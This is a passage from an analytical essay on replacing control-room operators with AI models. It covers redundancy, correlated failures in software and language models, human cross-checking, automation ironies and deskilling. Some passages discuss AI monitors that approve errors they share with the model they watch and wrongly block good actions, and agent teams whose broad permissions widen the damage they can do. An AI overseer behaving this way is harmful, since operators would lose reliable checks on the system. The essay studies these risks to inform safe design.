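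The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit point. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added waypoints to the plan, and the software accepted an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original version. It rejected the first two candidates because they did not. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

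The main system treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that it could not send corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, hit the same error and also disconnected. All this took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

NATS staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period. The controllers' computers held four hours of processed plans, but these went out of date as flights changed, so staff focused on aircraft already in the air. To keep traffic manageable, NATS and Eurocontrol limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, and to 30 by 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers,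 including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled, according to ITIJ's *New CAA interim report investigates air traffic control failure*. The review puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The repair was slow partly because the bad plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. The engineer on call needed an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS took more than four hours to bring in the manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineers, who understood how the queue and the processing system worked together, found the answer within about 30 minutes.

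No safety incidents were reported as a direct result of the failure, so the manual fallback protected people. It was slow, but it did not depend on the software that had failed, and aircraft that had not taken off could stay on the ground. Grid operators, by contrast, can hold back demand quickly only by cutting customers off. NATS estimated that for the manual fallback to reach 80% of the automatic system's capacity, it would need about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year, and that they would make more mistakes. The review panel accepted that the extra staff were not justified.

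The system had processed over 15 million flight plans without trouble. By the 3/*n* rule, that would support a failure rate below one in five million, but an addendum to the review weakens this evidence. The original 2018 software contained a check that would have sent the bad plan to staff and continued processing the others. The manufacturer dropped the check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known about it. The safer 2018 version presumably processed some of the 15 million plans.

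### Why separately written programs fail together

The panel asked NATS why the two systems did not run different software. NATS replied that it uses different programs for its most critical functions, such as radar and radio, but that developing and checking them is expensive. This approach is known as N-version programming. Several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system compares or votes on the results. Engineers hope the teams will make different mistakes.

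Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

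The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. One of the Virginia programs failed on only 71 tests, but two of the Californian programs also failed on all of those, so a system that voted among the three would have had no correct answer to choose from on those tests.

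About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. Several students worked from the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The students had found the same thing difficult, even though the specification was clear and they had not copied one another.

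A second program still provided a large benefit. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a single program failed an average of about 700 times in a million tests, while pairs with one program from each university failed together an average of about 11 times. If the programs had failed independently, the pairs would have averaged less than one joint failure.

Students wrote the programs, which were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, so the size of the effect may not carry over to industry. Knight and Leveson point out that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that nobody should calculate the method's reliability by assuming that the versions fail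 independently, not that the method fails. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that no experiment could justify that assumption at the failure rates life-critical systems require, because it would need too many tests.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a simple explanation for such results. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. For any one input, two programmers' mistakes can be completely independent, so both programs fail with probability θ². But the chance of a joint failure across all inputs is the average of θ², and

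average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the machines failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would equal the first term. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so joint failures are more common than the first term alone would give.

Suppose that two programs each fail with probability 0.001 on 99% of inputs and with probability 0.5 on the other 1%. The average failure rate of each is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599. If their failures were independent, both would fail together with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The actual probability is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, roughly 70 times as high. If the first program has just failed, the second has a 42% chance of failing too, because the input was probably a hard one.

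A hard input in a control room would be a rare emergency, which is when a backup matters most. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. In principle, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. Such pairs of methods are hard to find. Downer observes that engineers from similar professional cultures tend to arrive at similar designs when given the same description of a problem, and that nobody has a general measure of how different two designs are.

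### A second AI model as a backup

Cost was always the main obstacle to N-version programming, and language models that write code have lowered it. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program. A control room could just as easily add a second AI model to check the first or take over from it. Whether this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

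Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

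Chance is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people who get a question wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people on these questions, though they cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Kim and colleagues' figures also cover only the cases in which both models were wrong, so they indicate how often a comparison of two failed models would raise no alarm, but not how often a backup fails when the main model does.

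Worse, the more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed. On the four-option questions, other things being equal, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the ten-option questions, the increases were 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared underlying design and 5 for accuracy. Buying a backup from another supplier therefore helps somewhat, but an owner who wants the two best models available loses part of the benefit. The models in the study are well behind those of 2026, and if the trend has continued, today's would agree on their errors even more. Kim and colleagues say that a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

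Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the answers of others. A marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. It underrated better models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong. A model that supervises a control-room agent could likewise approve errors it shares and block good actions that it wrongly classes as errors.

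A second model can still be useful. If a server crashes or a network connection drops, an exact copy running elsewhere is a good backup. A different model should also catch some of the main model's random errors. It would help much less in an emergency that neither has trained for. The model in the earlier example fails in half of the 5% of emergencies missing from its simulator, or 2.5% of all emergencies. If two such models failed independently, they would fail together in 0.06% of emergencies. But if both trained in the same simulator, the same 5% is new to both. Assuming that one model's failure in a new emergency doesn't make the other's less likely, they fail together in at least 1.25% of all emergencies, so the backup at most halves the risk.

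Comparing models' decisions is harder than comparing answers to exam questions. Knight and Leveson had to give their students a standard way of comparing decimal numbers, because programs in an earlier experiment had seemed to disagree when they had only rounded differently. On a grid, two models may propose different switching plans that would both work, so disagreement does not prove that either is wrong. Carrying out half of each plan could be worse than carrying out either one in full.

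### What manages the backups

Backup units also need a manager, which decides when a unit has failed and which one to trust. Downer argues that this manager must be at least as reliable as the system it manages, since its failure can bring the whole system down. Duplicating the manager would only require another to choose between the two. He quotes a 1993 report to the American aviation regulator that describes some of these mechanisms as single points of failure that "just have to work correctly".

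A manager's design can also rest on a wrong assumption about how components fail. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, pitched upwards by itself because of a faulty accelerometer. According to Downer, there was a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer could not interpret correctly. A broken AI model may be even harder to recognise because it can keep producing fluent, plausible instructions.

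Adding backups can make a system less safe if a failing unit can damage the rest of it. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster, from an explosion or from losing both, is 2.8%. With four, it rises to 3.9%. Losing every engine becomes very unlikely, but twice as many engines can explode. Real explosions have also defeated redundancy. In 1989, debris from one engine cut all three hydraulic systems on United Airlines Flight 232. Similarly, if several AI agents can each open circuit breakers, every extra agent adds another chance of a harmful action, unless it needs the others' agreement to act.

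### Reducing what backups share

Engineers can answer much of this by making backups less alike than two copies of a program or two models trained on the same text, for example by giving them different inputs. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and a fault in one instrument often won't affect the others. At Three Mile Island, a sensor that detected the position of the relief valve itself would have shown that the panel light was wrong. Downer warns that different inputs are never fully independent, because moisture or a violent shock can damage several instruments together, but he accepts that varied designs do better than identical ones.

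Fallbacks can also be simple. A short program with one task has less room for faults, and engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a neural network. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in Gothenburg controlled by two separate programs. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Nobody had to work out which program was right, because stopping the trains was safe. After the Ariane accident, ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advised that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. A rocket in flight cannot stop safely, so continuing to send data would have been better than shutting down.

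NATS argued that stopping everything was the safest choice because its software could not determine whether one flight plan was bad or many. The review panel thought the system should have set the bad plan aside and carried on. The discovery that the 2018 software would have done this makes the panel's case much stronger.

Physical safeguards depend least on software. In many reactors, the control rods fall into the core under gravity when the power to their holding magnets fails. Such devices can still break, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did, but a programming error or a gap in a model's training cannot stop a rod from falling. Physical safeguards work best when the danger is easy to define and there is a safe state to return to. Cooling a reactor after the rods have dropped, or restarting a grid that has shut down to protect its equipment, still requires decisions that simple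 fallbacks do not make.

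## Backup spread across people

When both of NATS's flight-plan systems stopped in 2023, staff entered plans by hand, and the manufacturer's engineers eventually found the fault. Premise 3 is that backup machines can back up a model the way people like these back up one another. Whether this is true depends on what people contribute as backups and how often they make the same mistake at the same time.

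Distributed human redundancy means having several people with overlapping knowledge and different vantage points who can check, correct and stand in for one another. Engineers worked out a theory of redundant equipment decades ago, and D. M. Clarke's 2005 article *Human redundancy in complex, hazardous systems* proposed a theoretical framework for redundant people. Some of the engineering terms carry over easily. A controller who follows a colleague's work all day resembles a parallel unit, and an engineer on call at home resembles a standby. Unlike backup equipment, though, a colleague can also object that the task itself is a mistake.

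In aviation, designers keep adding backup machines while researchers look for ways to run a cockpit or a controller's desk with one person. Wies, Moehlenbrink and Jipp (2011), in *Monitoring principles in aviation and the importance of operator redundancy*, distinguish machines monitoring machines, monitoring between people and machines, and people monitoring people. A single-operator desk removes the last of these, and Wies and colleagues argue that nobody understands the consequences well enough. Replacing the remaining operator would leave only machines monitoring machines.

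### What colleagues do for one another

People most obviously help by noticing one another's errors. On an aircraft carrier, steel cables across the deck catch a landing aircraft, and an engine below deck controls how hard each cable pulls. If a crew sets the engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if they set it for one that is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, watched crews set these engines on two American carriers. Separate teams set four engines by hand in different compartments, people in two other places repeated the settings, and as many as a dozen listened in. Experienced listeners waited for something that did not fit the routine, rather than following every word, and reacted almost at once.

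By April 1987, one of these carriers, the *Enterprise*, had handled 250,000 such landings, which took about a million engine settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting that cost an aircraft. By the 3/*n* rule, this would support a rate below three in a million. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues put the rate of wrong settings with serious consequences at about one in a million, based on veterans' recollections of six or seven cases in twenty years. But the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the safety came from the listeners and how much from teams that set the engines correctly.

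Air traffic controllers at Shannon in Ireland check each other less formally. *Human communication, mutual awareness and system dependability* (Rognin and Blanquart, 2001) describes the two controllers who share each sector of airspace. One watches the radar while the other plans for aircraft that are about to arrive. They sit side by side and work from partly different information. The planner reads an aircraft's expected times from a paper strip, while the radar controller works them out from its position and speed. If the times do not match, one controller may have made a mistake. The planner also overhears the radar controller's instructions to pilots, and controllers on the telephone sometimes repeat the caller's words aloud so that others in the room know what is going on. Rognin and Blanquart did not count the errors that controllers caught this way, so their study does not show how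 well the checking works.

Questioning a diagnosis is harder than spotting a wrong setting, because the colleague has to doubt an explanation that everyone else finds convincing. The supervisor who suspected the relief valve at Three Mile Island had just arrived. Aircraft carrier crews try to make doubts easier to voice. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck must stop operations if they see a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong.

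People can also take over one another's work. Aircraft carriers have no room for spare departments, so they run units below capacity, which lets each absorb some of the work of another that fails, and they train people in several jobs. At Shannon, either controller can talk to the pilots and take on the other's tasks. A planner can take just a few calls from an overloaded colleague, while a standby computer usually takes over everything or nothing.

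Someone at a power station or substation can supply facts that no instrument in the control room measures. This information is valuable but easily wasted. Technicians called Red Eléctrica about voltage problems months before the Iberian blackout, but the problems continued.

Finally, people can regroup when the problem turns out to be different from what they expected. APSF (2003), an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, gives the example of firefighters who arrive at what they think is a garage fire, find hazardous materials, and completely reorganise the response. Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, who studied the control room of California's grid around 2000, found that operators also changed how they worked as conditions changed. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017) describes four ways of working. When things are calm, operators explore options in advance.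 When conditions become unstable, they improvise. As options run out, they resort to temporary fixes, and in an emergency they may impose a single plan on everyone connected to the network.

On this account, a crisis begins for operators when they start to lose options, which may be well before customers lose power. Operators may already be recovering options by the time the public notices. Managers who arrive late with a simple explanation can make matters worse. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, line crews, switching-station staff and dispatchers at the utility PG&E organised much of the restoration. The unit's director explained their success by saying that "mainly we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way". This is one manager's recollection of one success, so it is not strong evidence that the approach generally works.

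Operators still have to improvise when they get new software. In *Reliable Infrastructure*, Roe complains that companies have for decades put software into control rooms before it was ready, leaving operators to invent workarounds for its faults. He is a long-standing advocate for operators and gives no figures. But if he is right, some of the reliability that people credit to control software comes from the staff who compensate for its faults.

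### How often people fail together

If two operators each make a particular error with probability 0.01, and the errors are independent, both will make it with probability 0.0001. As with machines, the weak point is the assumption of independence. Dependence is the degree to which one person's or machine's failure makes another's more likely. The best-known way to calculate it for people comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator.

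An analyst first judges how closely two actions are connected, for instance by whether they happen close together in time and place. The analyst then chooses one of five levels. With *N* for the usual probability of the second error, each level has a formula for its probability once the first error has happened:

| Level of dependence | Chance of the second error, given the first | With *N* = 0.01 | Chance of both errors |
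|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

At moderate dependence, the pair fails about 15 times as often as two independent operators would. At high dependence, it fails about 50 times as often, and the second operator only about halves the risk. A third operator equally dependent on the second would roughly halve it again, to 0.0025, whereas an independent third operator would cut it a hundredfold.

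All five formulas are weighted averages. If *a* is the degree of dependence, the chance of the second error is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*

with *a* at 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, about 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. These percentages have no documented basis. According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, the handbook itself recommended revising them when better data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

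Yang and Park estimated the percentages from students starting up a simulated reactor. For the eight pairs of consecutive actions they list, the estimates range from 20% to 100%. Each is based on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, so they are very rough. They are also probably too high for actions in general, because every listed pair had at least one double failure, and a pair with none would have had an estimate of zero. Analysts also use the formulas for one person checking another, but the data don't test that use because the same student carried out both actions. The calculation is therefore useful for showing how much dependence matters, but not for predicting how often a real pair of operators will fail.

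In a newer model from the NRC, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for whoever acts next. If an operator closes the wrong valve, for example, a colleague who comes to check may find confusing readings and have less time to sort them out. This approach is closer to how accidents develop than choosing among five levels, but it is harder to do.

One reason people fail together is shared training. The whole crew at Three Mile Island had learned to fear a full pressuriser, so another operator from the same course would probably have cut the emergency water too. Two operators trained on one simulator can share a mistake, as can two programs written from one specification.

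Differences in rank can also stop people from backing each other up. In 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off at Tenerife while another Boeing 747 was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had cleared it. The captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, answered firmly that it had, and nobody pressed the point. The collision killed 583 people. The crew's overlapping knowledge had allowed the engineer to notice the danger, but he gave way to the captain.

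Colleagues may also each assume that the other has checked. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that hiring more guards could make a nuclear site less secure, partly because each guard might rely on the others to be vigilant. He also argued that managers who trusted the extra protection might take more risks, and that each new guard was another person who could help a thief. Overhearing has a similar weakness at Shannon, where a controller may wrongly believe that a colleague heard something, and neither has any reason to mention it. Rognin and Blanquart found that controllers usually switch to explicit messages when conditions get worse, but this switch does not correct earlier misunderstandings.

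Organisations can reduce these kinds of dependence by having the second person work out an answer before hearing the first person's, or by bringing in a checker who trained elsewhere. After Tenerife and other accidents, airlines began teaching junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen. These measures don't make two people independent, because both still look at the same displays and want to get through the same shift.

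### Do overlapping people explain good safety records?

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought that adding backups often made such systems less safe, because each backup was another part that could interact with the rest. His examples include the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

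Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied aircraft carrier flight operations, air traffic control and PG&E's management of its grid because these seemed to be exceptions. They called them "high-reliability organisations". They attributed the carriers' reliability to overlapping jobs, constant cross-checking and continual training. They were especially struck that the ships managed this while replacing almost the whole crew about every forty months.

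Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that researchers studying high reliability organizations had picked comparatively easy cases. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it causes harm. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. A sailor can safely stop flight operations alone because stopping rarely puts anyone in danger.

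*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, contrasts this kind of backup with the situation at a busy airport. A pilot who sees a danger on the runway should abandon the landing and climb away. But pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. More alert pilots would not solve the problem, because a pilot cannot see everything happening at the airport. The airport has to change its procedures or its runways. Similarly, a grid operator who disconnects a line to protect it can overload another line in a neighbouring region.

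The researchers chose organisations with good records and then looked at what they did, but a good record doesn't prove that any particular habit produced it. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the same research, illustrates this problem with an old army story. An inspecting officer asked what one step in a gun drill was for, and nobody knew. A veteran of the First World War eventually recognised it as a soldier holding the horses. Some of the overlap on a carrier may be just as useless. The book also points out that the researchers studied only parts of organisations, such as flight operations.

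Some of the critics' evidence is weak. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding of the *Enterprise* and the *Vincennes*'s shooting down of the Iranian airliner as signs that combat makes such crews less reliable. But the *Enterprise* hit a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues link the accident to a demanding exercise, not to combat. The accident does suggest that having people back each other up protects a ship less when the workload rises. Rochlin and colleagues also saw risks rise on another carrier after the Navy cut two weeks from its preparation for deployment. Perrow's argument may be circular, because he admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly by how often it had accidents.

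The critics say much less about power grids, which are the hardest case for their argument. On an ordinary afternoon, the Iberian grid has spare lines and reserve power, so a mistake spreads slowly enough for a colleague to catch it. Operators maintain much of that slack themselves, so how tightly coupled a grid is depends partly on how people run it. In the last half-minute before it collapsed, the Iberian grid was tightly coupled, and overlap among operators could not have helped. Human redundancy therefore does most good while a grid still has slack.

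Dulac and colleagues also call redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Shared design mistakes can defeat it, and so can decisions that are each reasonable but dangerous in combination. Their example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the vessel, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not see how their choices would combine. It's better to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a safe one.

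This is good advice to a designer, but it does little to support replacing people with models, because putting a model in the control room leaves the same hazards in place. The criticism also applies mainly to people who duplicate one another's work. A second operator who repeats the first one's check does not protect against a bad design, but a colleague who asks why the voltage keeps rising after every corrective switch may discover the flaw. High-reliability research shows that people can do this, but not how often they do.

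### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

A cyberattack in 2015 tested this more directly because it disabled the machines while staff were still available. On 23 December, intruders took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had got in months earlier through malicious email attachments and had stolen staff passwords. Some operators were locked out and watched the intruders use their mouse pointers to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power.

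According to a 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, the attackers also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands from the control centres to the substations, so the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with new computers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

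A backup model in the control centre would have been useless against this attack, however different its software, because its commands would have gone through the same broken devices. The crews succeeded because they operated the breakers in a way that shared almost nothing with the method the attackers had disabled. A second, entirely separate set of communication links could also have worked, but someone would have had to build it beforehand. The crews were already in place for other reasons, and their dispatchers could give them a new task by telephone.

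The attack is weaker evidence about judgement. Closing a breaker is a familiar task, and the national transmission grid supplying the three companies was still working, so nobody had to restart it from nothing. The attackers also got in through people. A company that replaced its control-room operators with a model might well keep its field crews, but it would need someone who could direct them when the model lost its data, and the local staff would need enough practice to work without the model.

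### Comparing the two kinds of backup

| | Backup machines | Backup people |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Milliseconds to seconds | Minutes to hours |
| Shared failures | The same software, training data or communication links can disable all of them | The same training, respect for rank or misplaced trust can mislead all of them |
| Response to the unforeseen | Usually limited to what the builders provided for | Can improvise and look for new facts, but often misread a new emergency |
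| Questioning the goal | Usually check one another against the same goal | Can object to the goal, if rank and custom allow it |
| Decay in idleness | Little, though hidden faults stay hidden and software goes out of date | Skill and teamwork fade without practice |
| Cost | Cheap to copy, expensive to make truly different | Expensive every year |

Premise 3 is true of many ordinary failures. If a server crashes, another server is a far better backup than a person. Machines may also be less dependent on one another than people are. The THERP formula gives an average dependence of about 1.5% for pairs of programs from different universities in Knight and Leveson's experiment. That is below the 5% that counts as low in the THERP handbook. The comparison is crude, since most of the tests were easy and the handbook's percentages were guesses, but it is a reason not to assume that people are the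 more independent backups.

The premise is much weaker for emergencies that a model's builders did not foresee. The research on language models' matching errors suggests that a second model is likely to be unprepared for them too. Operators may not have experienced such an emergency either, but they can send someone to look, call another control room or decide that the task itself has changed. How often this works is unknown. The burden of proof still falls on those who would remove the operators, because premise 3 is a claim that machines do this work as well as people do, and the evidence covers only the easier part of the work.

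### Could a team of AI agents work the same way?

A control room could run several AI agents instead of one model with a spare. One might watch the grid, another diagnose faults, a third look for errors in the diagnosis, and a fourth talk to power stations. This looks more like a human crew. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations of Three Mile Island, language models in junior roles challenged their seniors until a moderator program stopped them. If that holds outside the simulation, deference to rank may be easier to remove from a team of agents than from a cockpit crew.

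Giving agents different roles does not make them independent. If one language model plays all four roles, the critic looks for different things from the diagnostician but has the same knowledge and blind spots. Giving them different information probably helps more than giving them different roles. At Shannon, the two controllers catch each other's errors partly because one has the strips and the other has the radar. A critic that reads only the diagnostician's summary has nothing to compare it with, but might notice that the summary is wrong if it worked from separate instruments.

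Agents could take over one another's work almost instantly. Local information is harder to get, because somebody or something still has to be at the substation. A team that can regroup in an emergency by inventing new roles and using new equipment needs broad permissions, which also let it do more damage when it is wrong. Human crews face the same trade-off, which is one reason the carrier sailor's authority extends only to stopping flights.

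Developers could measure how much such a team gains from its extra members. Yang and Park's method works for agents as well as for students, and a simulator can supply far more trials. Suppose the diagnostician is wrong in 50 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, and the critic, which misses 5% of problems overall, misses 20 of those 50. The degree of dependence is then

*a* = (20/50 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.37

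or 37%, well above the THERP level for moderate dependence. The two agents fail together in 2% of the emergencies, eight times the 0.25% that independence would give. Developers could then change the critic's model, its training or its instruments and see which change brings *a* down most. To test premise 3 itself, they would also have to put human crews through the same emergencies, including some that neither the crews nor the agents' developers had seen before.

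## What is lost when operators are removed

By doing the work, operators also maintain their skills and train their successors. They sometimes invent a response that nobody had planned, and they can be asked afterwards to account for it. These contributions count against premise 4, which holds that replacement loses nothing else that safety needs.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process plants and cockpits where a computer does the routine work and a person stands by to take over. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest ones.

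Suppose ten operators share 30 serious faults a year, or three each. If a model takes over the easiest 95%, 1.5 faults a year remain, and each operator gets one about every seven years. Those faults will also be harder than most of the ones they used to practise on.

Operators who rarely use the controls become clumsy with them and may set off swings in the process that are hard to tell apart from the original fault. Their knowledge of the plant fades, because people recall best what they use often. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

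Even highly motivated people cannot monitor an automated system for more than about half an hour if little happens on the display. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to check those decisions.

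An advocate of replacement could answer that these are arguments against automating halfway, since full automation leaves no standby operators to fall out of practice. Bainbridge herself thought that failures lasting only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If companies cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

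Full automation avoids the ironies of automation only if the model can handle every hard case. If it sometimes fails, somebody has to restore the system. Its developers also need people who can tell a good decision from a bad one. NATS relied on experienced instructors to mark its AI agents, and DAgger needs an expert to correct the mistakes of the model that imitates them. Both tasks require operating skill, which nobody would use every day once models had replaced the operators.

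### How quickly skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows which way to steer turned off. Even so, their hand-flying was mostly sound, though a little rusty.

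The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. A computer normally follows the aircraft's position and moves on to the next leg of the route. Without it, only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach.

The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but five did not check it against the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instruments did no better than the rest.

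In a study by Casner and colleagues, an experimenter asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the ability to manage without it. The results are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. Those prone to daydreaming may already have been worse navigators. The study is still worrying for control rooms, where most of the work is diagnosis and keeping track.

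A study from medicine, though far from infrastructure, compared the same people before and after automation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they worked with AI on some days and without it on others. In the first three months, their detection rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%.

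This was an observational study, so AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

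When using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had slipped. That is possible, but a heavier workload or a change in patients would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, so the result makes these explanations more plausible.

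A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
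| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study that found no decline over three years at a single centre, though the research team included the AI system's developers.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in the Polish doctors may be temporary. If so, those doctors still knew how to find adenomas, but had got used to help and looked less hard on days without it. The Norwegian doctors had months to readjust. Operators whose model fails during an emergency would not have that time, so they would be more like the Polish doctors.

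These people were all still doing their jobs. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots did not fly for four months. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures had declined significantly. Former control room operators kept on call for years would need to retain their skills for far longer.

### Where the next experts come from

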